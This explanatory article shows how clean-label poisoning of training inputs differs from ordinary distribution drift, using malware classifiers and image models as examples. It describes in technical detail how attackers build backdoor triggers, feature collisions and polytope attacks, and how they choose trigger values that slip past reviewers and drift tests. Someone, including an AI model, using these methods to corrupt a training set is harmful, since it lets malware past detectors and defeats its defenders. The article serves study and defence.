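# Feature pollution in training data, and how to tell it from ordinary distribution drift

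## What is feature pollution, and why does it look like drift?

Feature pollution is the deliberate alteration of the inputs in a machine-learning training set, with every label left correct, to distort what the model learns. It is a form of data poisoning, the security term for attacks on training data. The most exposed models are those retrained regularly on outside data, such as spam filters and antivirus software. That data also changes for innocent reasons, such as developers releasing new versions of their programs or customers picking up new habits, and the labels stay correct then too. Researchers call this distribution drift, and a model usually has to follow it to stay accurate. A defender who notices that the inputs have changed can either train the model on the new data or discard it, and the data alone may not show which is right.

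### Examples, labels and representations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Engineers build one by collecting training examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, and running a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. For a classifier that detects malware (malicious software), x is a list of numbers describing a program file, such as its size or the version number in its header, and y is 0 for a harmless file and 1 for a malicious one. Each number in the list is called a feature. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) attacked models trained on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs with 2,351 features for each file.

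*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, splits a neural network into a feature extractor φ and a classifier f, so that its answer to an input x is f(φ(x)). The trained φ turns the input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and f produces the answer from that list. Inputs whose representations lie close together tend to get the same answer, whether or not they look alike to a person. An attacker can therefore change the model's answers without changing any labels, by altering training inputs in ways that move the representations or the boundary f draws between them.

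Statisticians describe the source of the examples by a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) measures how common each kind of input is, and p(y | x), the probability of y given x, measures how likely each label is for that input.

### Drift

When every example comes from the same p(x, y), the data are stationary. In practice they rarely are. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, mention the users of a recommendation system, whose tastes wander, and a sensor network in which one sensor suddenly breaks. Write p₀ for the distribution before such a change and p₁ for the distribution after it. The usual division, which *CaDrift* (2026) states in much this form, depends on which factor moved:

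- virtual drift, also known as covariate shift: p₀(x) ≠ p₁(x), while p₀(y | x) = p₁(y | x)
- real drift: p₀(y | x) ≠ p₁(y | x)

If a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable file) leaves a new mark in harmless software, the inputs change but no file's label does. This is virtual drift. If antivirus companies decide that aggressive advertising software now counts as malware, the same file gets a different label, which is real drift. "Concept drift" sometimes covers both and sometimes means only real drift, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

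*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that the categories of drift overlap, since a change inside one class, in p(x | y), will often change p(x) as well. Virtual drift has also been studied less than real drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) says the literature often treats it superficially, and separates a "zoom-in" form, where the data concentrate on part of the range already seen, from an "expansionary" form, where inputs appear from a region that was empty before. The expansionary form is presumably more attractive to an attacker, because the model has no earlier evidence about the new region and whoever supplies the first examples can strongly influence what it learns there.

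Drift also has a speed. Let pⱼ be the distribution behind the j-th example to arrive. In sudden drift, pⱼ is p₀ up to some example t and p₁ from then on. For incremental drift, which runs from example t₁ to example t₂, Korycki and Krawczyk write

pⱼ = (1 − αⱼ) · p₀ + αⱼ · p₁, with αⱼ = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

so that the weight on the new distribution climbs from 0 to 1. For gradual drift they take each example in the transition wholly from p₀ or wholly from p₁: pick a random number δ between 0 and 1, and use p₁ if δ ≤ αⱼ. Oddly, the two recipes come to the same thing. If δ is uniform and fresh for every example, the chance of using p₁ is exactly αⱼ, which is what the mixture formula gives.

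Verbal definitions distinguish incremental drift from gradual drift more clearly. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) defines incremental drift as a small, continuous change in the parameters of one process, and gradual drift as a period in which two processes coexist. Program files that grow slightly larger every month drift incrementally. Developers who switch one by one from an old compiler to a new one produce gradual drift, since each file comes from one compiler or the other. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes, however, that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift.

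Engineers watch for these changes with drift detectors, programs that compare new data, or a model's errors on them, with a reference period and raise an alarm when the difference is large enough. Some use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Others look for evidence against exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. None of these definitions includes the cause of a change, so a difference between p₀ and p₁ counts as drift whether a compiler vendor or a criminal is responsible.

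### Feature pollution among the attacks on training data

An attacker can alter a file so that a trained classifier misjudges it, which is called evasion, or interfere with the classifier's training, which is called poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning by what the attacker changes. Label modification, typically label flipping, makes some labels wrong and leaves the inputs unchanged. Input modification changes only the inputs. Data modification changes both, or adds examples that the attacker made up from scratch.

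Feature pollution is the modification of inputs in training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam padded with long strings of words from legitimate mail. The padded messages were correctly labeled as spam, but training on them made the filter block more legitimate mail.

Attackers often can't change the labels, because someone else assigns them. Even when they can, they have a reason not to, because a reviewer can catch a wrong label. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, observes that attacks that change only the inputs survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

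"Feature pollution" is not a standard term. Most of the literature calls it "clean-label poisoning", after the clean-label attacks proposed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). A survey from the same year, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), uses the term "input manipulation", but its definition allows the attacker to change labels too. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) calls poisoning in general "contamination of the training data", whether it affects features, labels or both. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Severi and colleagues use "feature space" for the attributes that a program extracts from a file, whereas *SAGE* uses it for the model's internal representation.

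"Clean-label" has no single definition. *Poison Frogs!* requires that the examples look correctly labeled to an expert, while NIST requires only that the attacker has no control over the labels. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but an attacker with no control over labels could still submit a file confusing enough that the labeling software mislabels it. That would be clean-label poisoning under NIST's definition but not feature pollution, which requires a correct label.

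Attacks differ in their goal as well as in what the attacker alters. Cinà and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate attacks, which raise the model's overall error rate, from targeted attacks, which make it fail on particular inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training inputs so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Researchers describe such attacks by their polluted fraction and attack success rate. The polluted fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or supplied. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the trained model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

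### Two terms that sound similar

"Feature contamination" is a different problem that arises with clean data and ordinary training, without an attacker. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed that neural networks learn background features along with the useful ones, even when the background has no correlation with the label. They proved this for a simple two-layer network. Its neurons respond unequally to the two classes, so the training steps that strengthen their response to useful features also strengthen their response to background features. When the background later changes, the network makes more mistakes.

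"Data pollution" can also suggest test questions that have leaked into training data, though this is usually called leakage or contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "contamination" for the case where a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is itself in the training materials. In an example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the language model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one question from a science quiz and then wrote out the following test questions in order, each with its correct answer. Such leakage inflates a model's score and can happen without hostile intent. In *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), "input-only contamination" means that the questions leaked without their answers, though the phrase is easily misread as referring to attacks that alter only inputs.

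### Five hundred files, two histories

Suppose a security company retrains its malware classifier every month on 50,000 harmless files and a stock of malicious ones. This month, 500 of the harmless files have a value in one attribute that no file had before, such as a version number in the header. In one case, a compiler vendor has shipped an update, and the 500 files are ordinary programs built with it. In the other, an attacker has taken 500 harmless programs, changed that attribute to the same new value, and uploaded them. The 500 files are byte-for-byte identical in both cases, and so is the rest of the training data. The labels are correct in both cases, because all 500 programs are harmless.

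The case is invented, but its parts are realistic. According to Severi and colleagues, security companies get many of their files from platforms where anyone can upload, including attackers. The platforms label each file by running a set of antivirus engines on it, which the attacker does not control. Companies also want a variety of files, including custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of different compilers, so an unfamiliar harmless file is not unusual. The researchers built a tool that could set 17 of EMBER's attributes in Windows programs without breaking the programs. Their attacks worked when 1% of the training set was polluted, and the best of them still did damage at 0.25%. The example's 500 polluted files are 1% of its 50,000 harmless files, or 0.5% of the whole training set if the company trains on as many malicious ones. The example is simpler than most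 real attacks, whose triggers usually combine several attributes. The researchers got strong results with eight attributes against one type of model.

The share of harmless files with the new value rises from 0 to 0.01, and p(y | x) doesn't change. Both histories have the form of sudden, expansionary virtual drift. The speed of the change doesn't help tell them apart, because a compiler update can be as abrupt as an attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance distributed by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, nevertheless suggests that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack.

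If the company also uses the same settings and the same random seed, it ends up with the same model in both histories. That model may well have learned that the new version number is a mark of harmless software. After a compiler update this is more or less true, and the company wants the model to learn it, since otherwise the classifier may start flagging honest programs. After the attacker's upload, it is the point of the exercise: the attacker puts the same number on malware, and the classifier lets it through. The two histories differ in who intends to use that value next, and the files hold no information about this. (The model from the innocent history has the same weakness, for that matter. It is just that nobody planned it, and perhaps nobody will notice.)

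For cases of this kind, it is possible to prove that no test that uses only the files can distinguish these two histories. There is more evidence outside the files, such as which account uploaded them and when. A record of where each piece of data came from, who changed it and when is called its provenance.

No fixed policy solves the company's problem. Its classifier will fall behind the software people really use if the company discards everything unfamiliar, but will learn from attackers if it trains on all of it. Korycki and Krawczyk make the same complaint about methods for data streams, arguing that a learner that treats every new distribution as corrupt cannot adapt at all.

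### Three causes of change

People also change data on purpose for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's training set, so not every change is an accident or an attack.

Malware authors, for example, rewrite their programs to keep them working and to avoid detection. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, follow Android malware over ten years. They describe Airpush, a family of advertising software whose 2014 version used a timer to push notifications every 24 hours. Android 8.0 later restricted what apps could do in the background, and a newer version of Airpush achieved the same result in a different way. In their threat model, malware authors may alter features deliberately, as long as they don't know how the detector works, and the result counts as natural drift. Surveys of drift also count deliberate adaptation as drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*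 (2025) illustrates gradual drift with fraudsters who adapt their techniques over months.

A change can therefore be unintended, as with the compiler update; deliberate but aimed at something other than training, as with malware that dodges detection; or deliberate and aimed at training. Only the last kind is feature pollution. The other two are drift, even when a criminal causes them.

Zheng and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. They call an attack adversarial when it relies on knowledge of the detector, and they leave such attacks out of their study. But an author can study a detector closely and tailor a file to evade it without caring what next month's model learns. If that file later ends up in the training set, it changes the data but isn't pollution, because the author wasn't trying to influence training.

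An attacker can also pollute data while knowing very little. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied models that learn one task after another. Their attacker could corrupt only the current task's data and had no access to the model or to other tasks. Standard image corruptions were enough to damage both what the model had already learned and its ability to learn more. An engineer who found the degraded images would probably suspect a bad camera before an attack.

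The class in which the change appears can sometimes help identify the cause. Malware authors who want to evade detection alter malicious files and have no reason to alter harmless ones, while the attack that Severi and colleagues designed puts its trigger in harmless files. A new pattern among the harmless files is therefore evidence against evasion. A compiler update could still explain it, which is why the example of the 500 files compares pollution with an accident rather than with evasion by malware authors.

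Korycki and Krawczyk call this kind of hostile change adversarial concept drift, a broader category than feature pollution because it also includes flipped labels. They distinguish it from noise, such as faulty measurements or annotators' mistakes, which can also mislead a model but is unintentional. They argue that existing detectors cannot tell valid drift from adversarial drift because they measure how much two distributions differ without examining what the new examples contain.

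Retraining a model to keep up with drift can give an attacker the chance to corrupt it. NIST describes systems that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these systems on recent data because the plant's normal readings drift. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors, so that the detector learns to accept such signals and misses the real attack later.

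## How can changing only the inputs mislead a model?

A model in training will use any property of the inputs that helps it match the labels. An attacker who can't touch the labels can still influence which properties are there to find. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write down the problem this attacker faces when the goal is to get one particular input misclassified. Let t be that input, y′ the wrong answer the attacker wants for it, D the training set with the polluted examples in it, and w the model's internal numbers. The attacker alters the polluted examples so as to

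minimize ℓ(t, y′; w*), where w* minimizes ℓ(D; w)

The loss ℓ measures how far the model's answers are from the given labels. The first half of the formula expresses the attacker's goal, which is for the trained model to answer y′ for t, and the second half describes the defender's ordinary training. Solving the problem exactly would require a full training run for every small change to the polluted examples, so attackers approximate the solution.

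### Feature collision

The attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* gets around the training run by working on representations. Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake a certain photo of a fish, the target t, for a dog. The attacker takes a photo of a dog, the base b, and computes a polluted photo

p = the x that minimizes ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

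The first term is the squared distance between the representations of x and the fish photo, which are the lists of numbers the feature extractor φ produces from them. The second term is the squared difference, pixel by pixel, between x and the original dog photo. It keeps x looking like a dog, so that a reviewer will correctly label it "dog". A larger β keeps x closer to the dog photo but leaves its representation farther from that of the fish. Both terms can be small together because φ is a very irregular function of a great many pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the representation.

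A small example shows what this does to the classifier. Suppose representations have only two numbers, and the classifier is the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The training set has dogs at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and fish at (4, 0) and (7, 4). The boundary is then the vertical line x₁ = 2. The target fish, which is not in the training set, sits at (3, 4), on the correct side. Now the attacker adds a polluted dog whose representation is also (3, 4). The old line puts this dog among the fish, which contradicts its label, so training has to move the line. The widest gap now lies between the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and the segment from (4, 0) to (7, 4), and the new boundary is

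4x₁ − 3x₂ = 8

At (3, 4) the left-hand side is 0, which is less than 8, so the polluted dog is on the dogs' side, as is the target fish. The line has turned by about 37 degrees. All four original examples are still on their correct sides, and every label in the training set is true.

Real networks behaved much like this when their feature extractor stayed fixed. In one experiment in *Poison Frogs!*, the researchers took a network already trained to recognize objects and retrained only its last layer, on 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish. This is called transfer learning, and it is a common way to build a classifier from little data. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single polluted photo, and it succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, and accuracy on other photos fell by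 only 0.2 percentage points. The attack never failed partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights with which to fit 1,801 photos, so it could always fit the polluted one. *Poison Frogs!* warns against expecting 100% success in general.

When the researchers let training change every layer, a single polluted image stopped working. Training corrected the flaw in the early layers that had made the collision possible, so the polluted image moved back among its own class and the target stayed where it was. To prevent this, the researchers used 50 polluted images made from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. The network could then no longer learn features that separated the target from all 50. This attack made a model classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It also worked by a different mechanism, in which the boundary rotated by a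 fraction of a degree and the target's representation moved across it.

Reviewers seem unlikely to catch these changes. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the examples with altered inputs and correct labels, which is close to what guessing would give.

### When the attacker doesn't know the model

The collision depends on φ, and an attacker usually doesn't know which extractor the defender will use. The attacker can train several substitute networks and look for an image that collides with the target in all of them, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that this requirement is too strict for one image. Each network adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match, and the easiest way to match them all is to draw the target into the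 picture. In their example, polluted photos of hooks began to show a fish's tail.

Their alternative was to surround the target. They look for several polluted images p₁, …, pₖ whose representations have the target's representation as a weighted average:

φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + cₖφ(pₖ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and c₁ + … + cₖ = 1

The target lies inside the polytope (the many-sided solid) whose corners are the polluted representations, so any linear classifier that labels the polluted images correctly will misclassify the target. A linear classifier gives each representation a score and labels it "dog" if the score is positive. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so if every corner scores above zero, every point inside the polytope does too. If the target were outside the polytope, a straight boundary could separate it from the corners, so some linear classifier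 would label the polluted images correctly without misclassifying the target.

In the two-dimensional example, the attacker could use polluted dogs at (3, 2) and (3, 6). The target's position, (3, 4), is halfway between them, so any line with both on the dogs' side has the target there as well. The polluted images now only have to enclose the target instead of matching its position, which is easier to achieve in a network that the attacker has never examined. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% against unknown networks with 1% of the training set polluted.

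*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in the polytope attack. The optimization stops as soon as the target is inside the polytope, so the target tends to end up just within the surface, and a slightly different network may leave it outside. They fixed all the weights at 1/k, which pulls the target to the middle and also removes the slowest step of the computation. The older attack needed about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five images, and the new one ran roughly 12 times as fast. Its success rate was 7 percentage points higher on average when only the last layer was retrained, and 27 points higher when all layers were. Aiming at several photos of the same object at once raised success against photos of it that the attacker had never used to almost 50%, which matters in practice because two photos of an object are rarely identical.

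### How often these attacks succeed

Researchers tested the early attacks under such different conditions that their success rates were hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built a common benchmark and found that the results depended heavily on the setup. Aghakhani and colleagues quote its figures for networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best attack succeeded 26% of the time and every other attack less than 3%. On a larger image set, Bullseye Polytope had the highest success rate, at 44%.

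The 26% figure is for gradient matching, an attack that doesn't use the geometry. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. The attacker works out which step would teach the model the wrong answer for the target, then alters correctly labeled images until the steps they cause point the same way. As the model learns the correct labels for these images, it also moves toward the attacker's answer for the target.

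In a version of their study revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues re-examined gradient matching on CIFAR-10. They took 100 images of planes and tried to make the model classify each one as each of the nine other classes, with 1% of the training set polluted and eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 79%. Most of the gap between this and the benchmark's 26% presumably comes from the attacker's knowledge of the training data, the network's design and the training method. Xu and colleagues note that performance drops severely when an attacker has to rely on substitute models.

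Success also varied widely around the average. In 59% of the 900 attempts, the attack worked in all eight runs, while in 17% it worked in fewer than 40% of them. The difference depends largely on the target. Xu and colleagues repeatedly trained clean models and counted how often they classified each image correctly during training. The attack worked 94% of the time on images that the models often got wrong. On images that they classified confidently throughout, the rate dropped as low as 47% for some choices of wrong class. The 2018 experiments had found a similar pattern. With 50 polluted frog images, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen planes but 70% of the planes that the network classified with the least confidence.

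A defender can therefore rank inputs by risk before an attack. Xu and colleagues propose a second measure that needs only the clean model's weights. It is the size of the smallest single training step that would change the model's answer for the target to y′. Targets that need a larger step are harder to poison.

### Triggers in correctly labeled examples

Unlike the attacks described so far, which target inputs picked in advance, a trigger works on any input the attacker can add it to. In the ordinary form, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and mislabels them, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. In the clean-label form, the attacker adds the pattern only to examples that already belong to the class they want the model to predict, which for a malware author is "harmless."

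Suppose the company trains on 50,000 harmless files, including the 500 with a new version number, and 50,000 malicious files, none of which have that number. A simple classifier that counts occurrences, adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, will estimate that the version number is 501 times as likely to appear in a harmless file as in a malicious one. The counts are accurate, but they will mislead the classifier next month, when the attacker puts the same version number on malware.

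Now suppose the attacker uses a common value, one that appears in 20,000 harmless files and 5,000 malicious ones. It already favors "harmless" by a factor of 4, and another 500 harmless files with that value raise the factor to 4.1 at most. A rare value gives the attacker far more influence per file, but it stands out in any table of values, where a common one is easy to overlook.

Severi and colleagues built their attack on malware classifiers around the choice of which attributes to change and what values to give them. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each attribute contributes to a model's answer, to find the attributes that mattered most to the classifier. One strategy then gave those attributes values that almost no file in the data had. Another looked for common values that already counted toward "harmless." The stealthiest strategy chose attributes one at a time, searching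 for each new value only among files that had all the values chosen so far. The finished trigger was a combination found in real harmless files, so neither the individual values nor their combination was unusual. An inspector who looks for strange values in single columns will find the first kind of trigger but probably miss the last.

Clean-label triggers are also harder for a model to learn, because the ordinary features of a correctly labeled example already explain its label well enough. In a mislabeled example, only the trigger explains the label, so training has to use it. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a competition between the trigger and the normal content of the class, which makes fixed patterns hard to use. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but stealthier than those with wrong labels. Attackers usually strengthen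 them by using a model to compute the changes to the inputs. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), this typically requires more elaborate optimization, and either inside knowledge of the defender's model or substitute data.

Recent work has addressed the handicap in two ways. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), on speech recognition, combines a trigger with feature collision. The attacker adds a trigger sound to recordings from one class and notes their representations, then alters correctly labeled recordings from the desired class until their representations fall in the same region. Training assigns that region to the desired class, so the model will later put recordings with the trigger in that class too. *Checkerboard* uses no model to design its trigger. It derives a fixed pixel pattern mathematically from standard assumptions about the statistics of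 natural images, so the attacker needs neither a substitute network nor the defender's data.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) applies the idea to cars that train a shared classifier without pooling their data. The attacker takes 10% of the benign records and overwrites their most informative features with values typical of extreme malicious records. The model learns to accept those values as benign, and the attacker then adds them to malicious inputs. Accuracy on clean data stayed nearly constant as the number of attacked participants grew, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack.

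The labels in that experiment may no longer be correct, though. Severi and colleagues changed real programs and kept them working, so a harmless program stayed harmless. Overwriting numbers in a table does not guarantee this, because a record with several features at malicious extremes may not describe anything benign that could really happen. Nobody can check whether its original label is still true. The same doubt applies to most clean-label attacks on tables of numbers.

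### Unlearnable examples

A different kind of attack aims to make the whole training set useless. Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced it in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) as a form of protection for people who post photos online and don't want companies to train on them. The method adds a faint pattern δᵢ to each photo xᵢ, and chooses the patterns together with a model's weights w to

minimize ℓ(x₁ + δ₁, y₁; w) + … + ℓ(xₙ + δₙ, yₙ; w), with every δᵢ too small to notice

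Changes to training photos can mislead a model by making the photos too easy to classify. The changes make the loss as small as possible, whereas an evasion attack looks for the small change that makes it as large as possible. For example, suppose ear shape distinguishes cats from dogs in 90% of photos, and someone adds one invisible pattern to every cat photo and another to every dog photo. The patterns give the right answer 100% of the time and are simpler to detect than ear shape. A model that relies on them gets a perfect score in training, so training does little to teach it about ears. On new photos, which have no pattern, it is only slightly more accurate than guessing.

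This shortcut works only if it is present in nearly all the training photos. If a good share of them are clean, the model still has to learn from the ears to classify those photos correctly. Huang and colleagues found that the protection weakened quickly once part of the training set was clean. The polluted fraction has to be close to 1, whereas the targeted attacks above needed about 0.01. The effect is also hard to hide because, as Aghakhani and colleagues point out, a defender can always catch a general loss of accuracy by testing the model on a private set of trusted examples.

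This counts as feature pollution whether the motive is privacy or sabotage. Zhao and colleagues describe a related attack in which a generative model produces correctly labeled examples designed to ruin the classifier that trains on them. Shortcuts also arise by accident. If one hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on its images and that hospital treats the sickest patients, a model may learn to detect the mark instead of the disease. When the hospital replaces the scanner, accuracy falls, as it does for the cat and dog classifier on clean photos.

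### Attacks on fair representations

Some engineers train a model's feature extractor so that its representation, z, contains as little information as possible about a chosen attribute, a. A lender might do this to keep its software from using a customer's sex. The standard measure is the mutual information I(a, z), which is zero when z contains no information about a. In that case, any classifier built on z also has no information about a.

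Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, set out to bring the information back. Their attacker alters only the nonsensitive features of some training records and leaves both the label and the sensitive attribute alone. The attacker would like to maximize I(a, z), but there is no formula for it that could guide the changes. They substituted a measure of how far apart the two groups are in the representation:

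s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (S₀ + S₁)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average representations of the two groups, and S₀ and S₁ measure how widely each group is spread. When each record is represented by a single number, s is the squared distance between the averages divided by the sum of the two variances. If both groups have variance 1 and their averages are 1 apart, s is 0.5, and telling the groups apart is mostly guesswork. If the averages are 3 apart, s is 4.5, and most records can be matched to the correct group.

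The attacker then uses gradient matching, altering the records until the training steps they cause also increase s. To keep the changes inconspicuous, the attacker keeps every altered value within the range found in the clean data and adds a penalty that discourages changing many features at once. Liu and colleagues tried this on four methods for learning fair representations, using census records, where the sensitive attribute was sex, and German credit records, where it was age. Polluting 5 to 15% of the training data made it easier for a simple classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from the representations, and 5% was often enough. Earlier attacks were less reliable, even though some could flip labels or change the sensitive attribute itself. Against one of the four methods on the credit data, only one of four earlier attacks worked at every pollution level tested.

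They also derived a minimum for the polluted fraction:

P/N ≥ c + αCσ² / (2n‖∇U‖²) + αC/2

P is the number of polluted records out of N, α the size of the training steps, n the number of records in each step's batch, σ the noise in the gradients, and ∇U the gradient of the attacker's goal. C limits how abruptly the gradients can change, and c is a small constant. According to the formula, smaller batches and noisier gradients both raise the number of records the attacker needs, so either may work as a defense. The formula assumes the attacker has already matched the gradients well. It also assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, so the 5% is a worst-case figure.

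A later attack on fairness, described in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025), looks similar but is neither feature pollution nor clean-label poisoning, because it changes labels and adds data. The attacker adds new records without altering existing ones. Each new record is built from a real one for which a substitute model's answer does not already follow the person's group, and the attacker sets its label to match the group. Chan and Tong prove that enough such records will make a naive Bayes classifier (which multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent) predict purely by group. The attack is much easier to notice than the paper's summary suggests. When the attacker added as many records as the dataset originally held, the gap between the groups in favorable predictions widened by more than half the full scale in nine of twelve tests. But accuracy fell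 by more than 0.2 in ten of the twelve, and few companies would put such a model into service.

### What an attacker can do with only genuine examples

The attacks above rely on particular models and on computed changes to the inputs. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) shows, for any learning method, how much harm an attacker can do using only examples that could have turned up anyway. Its attack model takes an older one, in which an adversary controls a random share of the data, and adds the requirement that labels be correct. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) treats the 2017 paper as the first theoretical study of clean-label attacks.

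Training examples arrive one at a time from a distribution D. The attacker controls each example with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker can replace a controlled example with any example that D could have produced, so wrong labels are not allowed. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that the examples came from the original source.

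Suppose that without interference the learner's average error on a chosen test input is μ, and that this error has variance ν over random training sets. They prove that some attacker can raise the average error to at least

μ + pν / (1 + pμ − p) − ξ

where ξ is a gap that the attacker can make as small as desired with more computing time. For a classifier that is either right or wrong, trained by a procedure with no randomness of its own, ν equals μ(1 − μ). Leaving out ξ, the bound then simplifies to

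μ / (1 − p(1 − μ))

If the model gets the input wrong for 10% of training sets, an attacker can raise that to about 10.1% with p = 0.01, to 11% with p = 0.1, and to 18% with p = 0.5. These effects are small compared with the 79% for gradient matching with 1% of the data, but the theorem doesn't require a weakness in a particular model or a strange-looking input. No general guarantee can be much better, because for some quantities that depend on the training data, even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot achieve substantially more than pν. If μ is zero, the bound guarantees no increase, since there is no existing error to amplify.

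The attack behind the theorem filters genuine examples. When the attacker gets control of an example, they draw a candidate from D, simulate how training would continue from there, and tend to reject candidates that would help the learner with the chosen input. In an even weaker version, the attacker can only keep the original example or swap it for one fresh random draw. The error then rises to μ(1 + p) / (1 + pμ), which is 14% for μ = 0.1 and p = 0.5. The attacker edits no files in this version and only influences which genuine ones arrive, so this barely counts as altering inputs.

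The results are more reassuring when the attacker wants to raise the error in general rather than on a particular input. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider a learner that succeeds on clean data by picking any rule that fits all its examples, where at least one rule available to it fits the true labels perfectly. They show that this learner still succeeds for every p below 1. About (1 − p)n of its n examples are untouched random draws, and a rule that fits all the examples fits those too, so the attack leaves the learner with less useful data but does not mislead it. Wrong labels would be far worse, because an attacker who controls half the examples and can label them freely can turn the labels into pure noise.

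This protection disappears if the attacker can look at each example before deciding whether to replace it. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of file, and the attacker may replace 10% of the examples. Kinds 1 to 19 are harmless, and the learner has to find out whether kind 20 is. Kind 20 makes up about 5% of the data, so the attacker can replace all of those files with harmless files of kind 19. The training data then contains no files of kind 20, so the learner can only guess whether they are harmless, and its expected error stays at about 2.5% however much data it collects. Every label it trains on is correct. The company's records show that one kind of file has stopped arriving, which also happens when people stop using it.

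## Do standard drift tests notice polluted data?

Standard drift tests sometimes notice polluted data, but their alarms do not identify the cause. Suppose the security company compares this month's 50,000 harmless files with last month's 50,000. Any test computed from the files gives the same result whether a compiler vendor or an attacker produced the 500 files with a new version number. Whether a test raises an alarm depends on which test it is, how many files it compares and how many attributes it checks.

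### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one attribute at a time. For any value z, let F₀(z) be the share of last month's files whose value is z or lower, and F₁(z) the same share for this month. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F₀(z) − F₁(z)|

Two samples from the same source differ a little by chance, so the test raises an alarm only when D exceeds a threshold. With n files in each sample and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is approximately

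√(ln(2/α) / n)

A small polluted fraction cannot move D very far. If a share ε of this month's files is polluted and the rest are distributed like last month's, then F₁ − F₀ = ε(G − F₀), where G is the curve for the polluted files alone. G and F₀ both lie between 0 and 1, so apart from chance variation D is at most ε, which is 0.01 for 500 files in 50,000. D reaches this limit only if the new version number lies above or below all the old ones. If the new number has half the old files on either side, D is 0.005.

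For 50,000 files a month and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.0086. A test of the version number alone would therefore raise an alarm if the new number is the highest so far, as one would expect after a compiler update. But the company doesn't know in advance which attribute to test. EMBER has 2,351 attributes, and testing each at 5% would produce up to about 118 false alarms a month even if the data hadn't changed. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to 0.0151, so the new version number would no longer raise an alarm.

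| Files in each sample | Attributes tested | Threshold for D | Files with a new highest value needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.0086 | 430 |
| 50,000 | 2,351 | 0.0151 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.061 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 2,351 | 0.107 | 108 |

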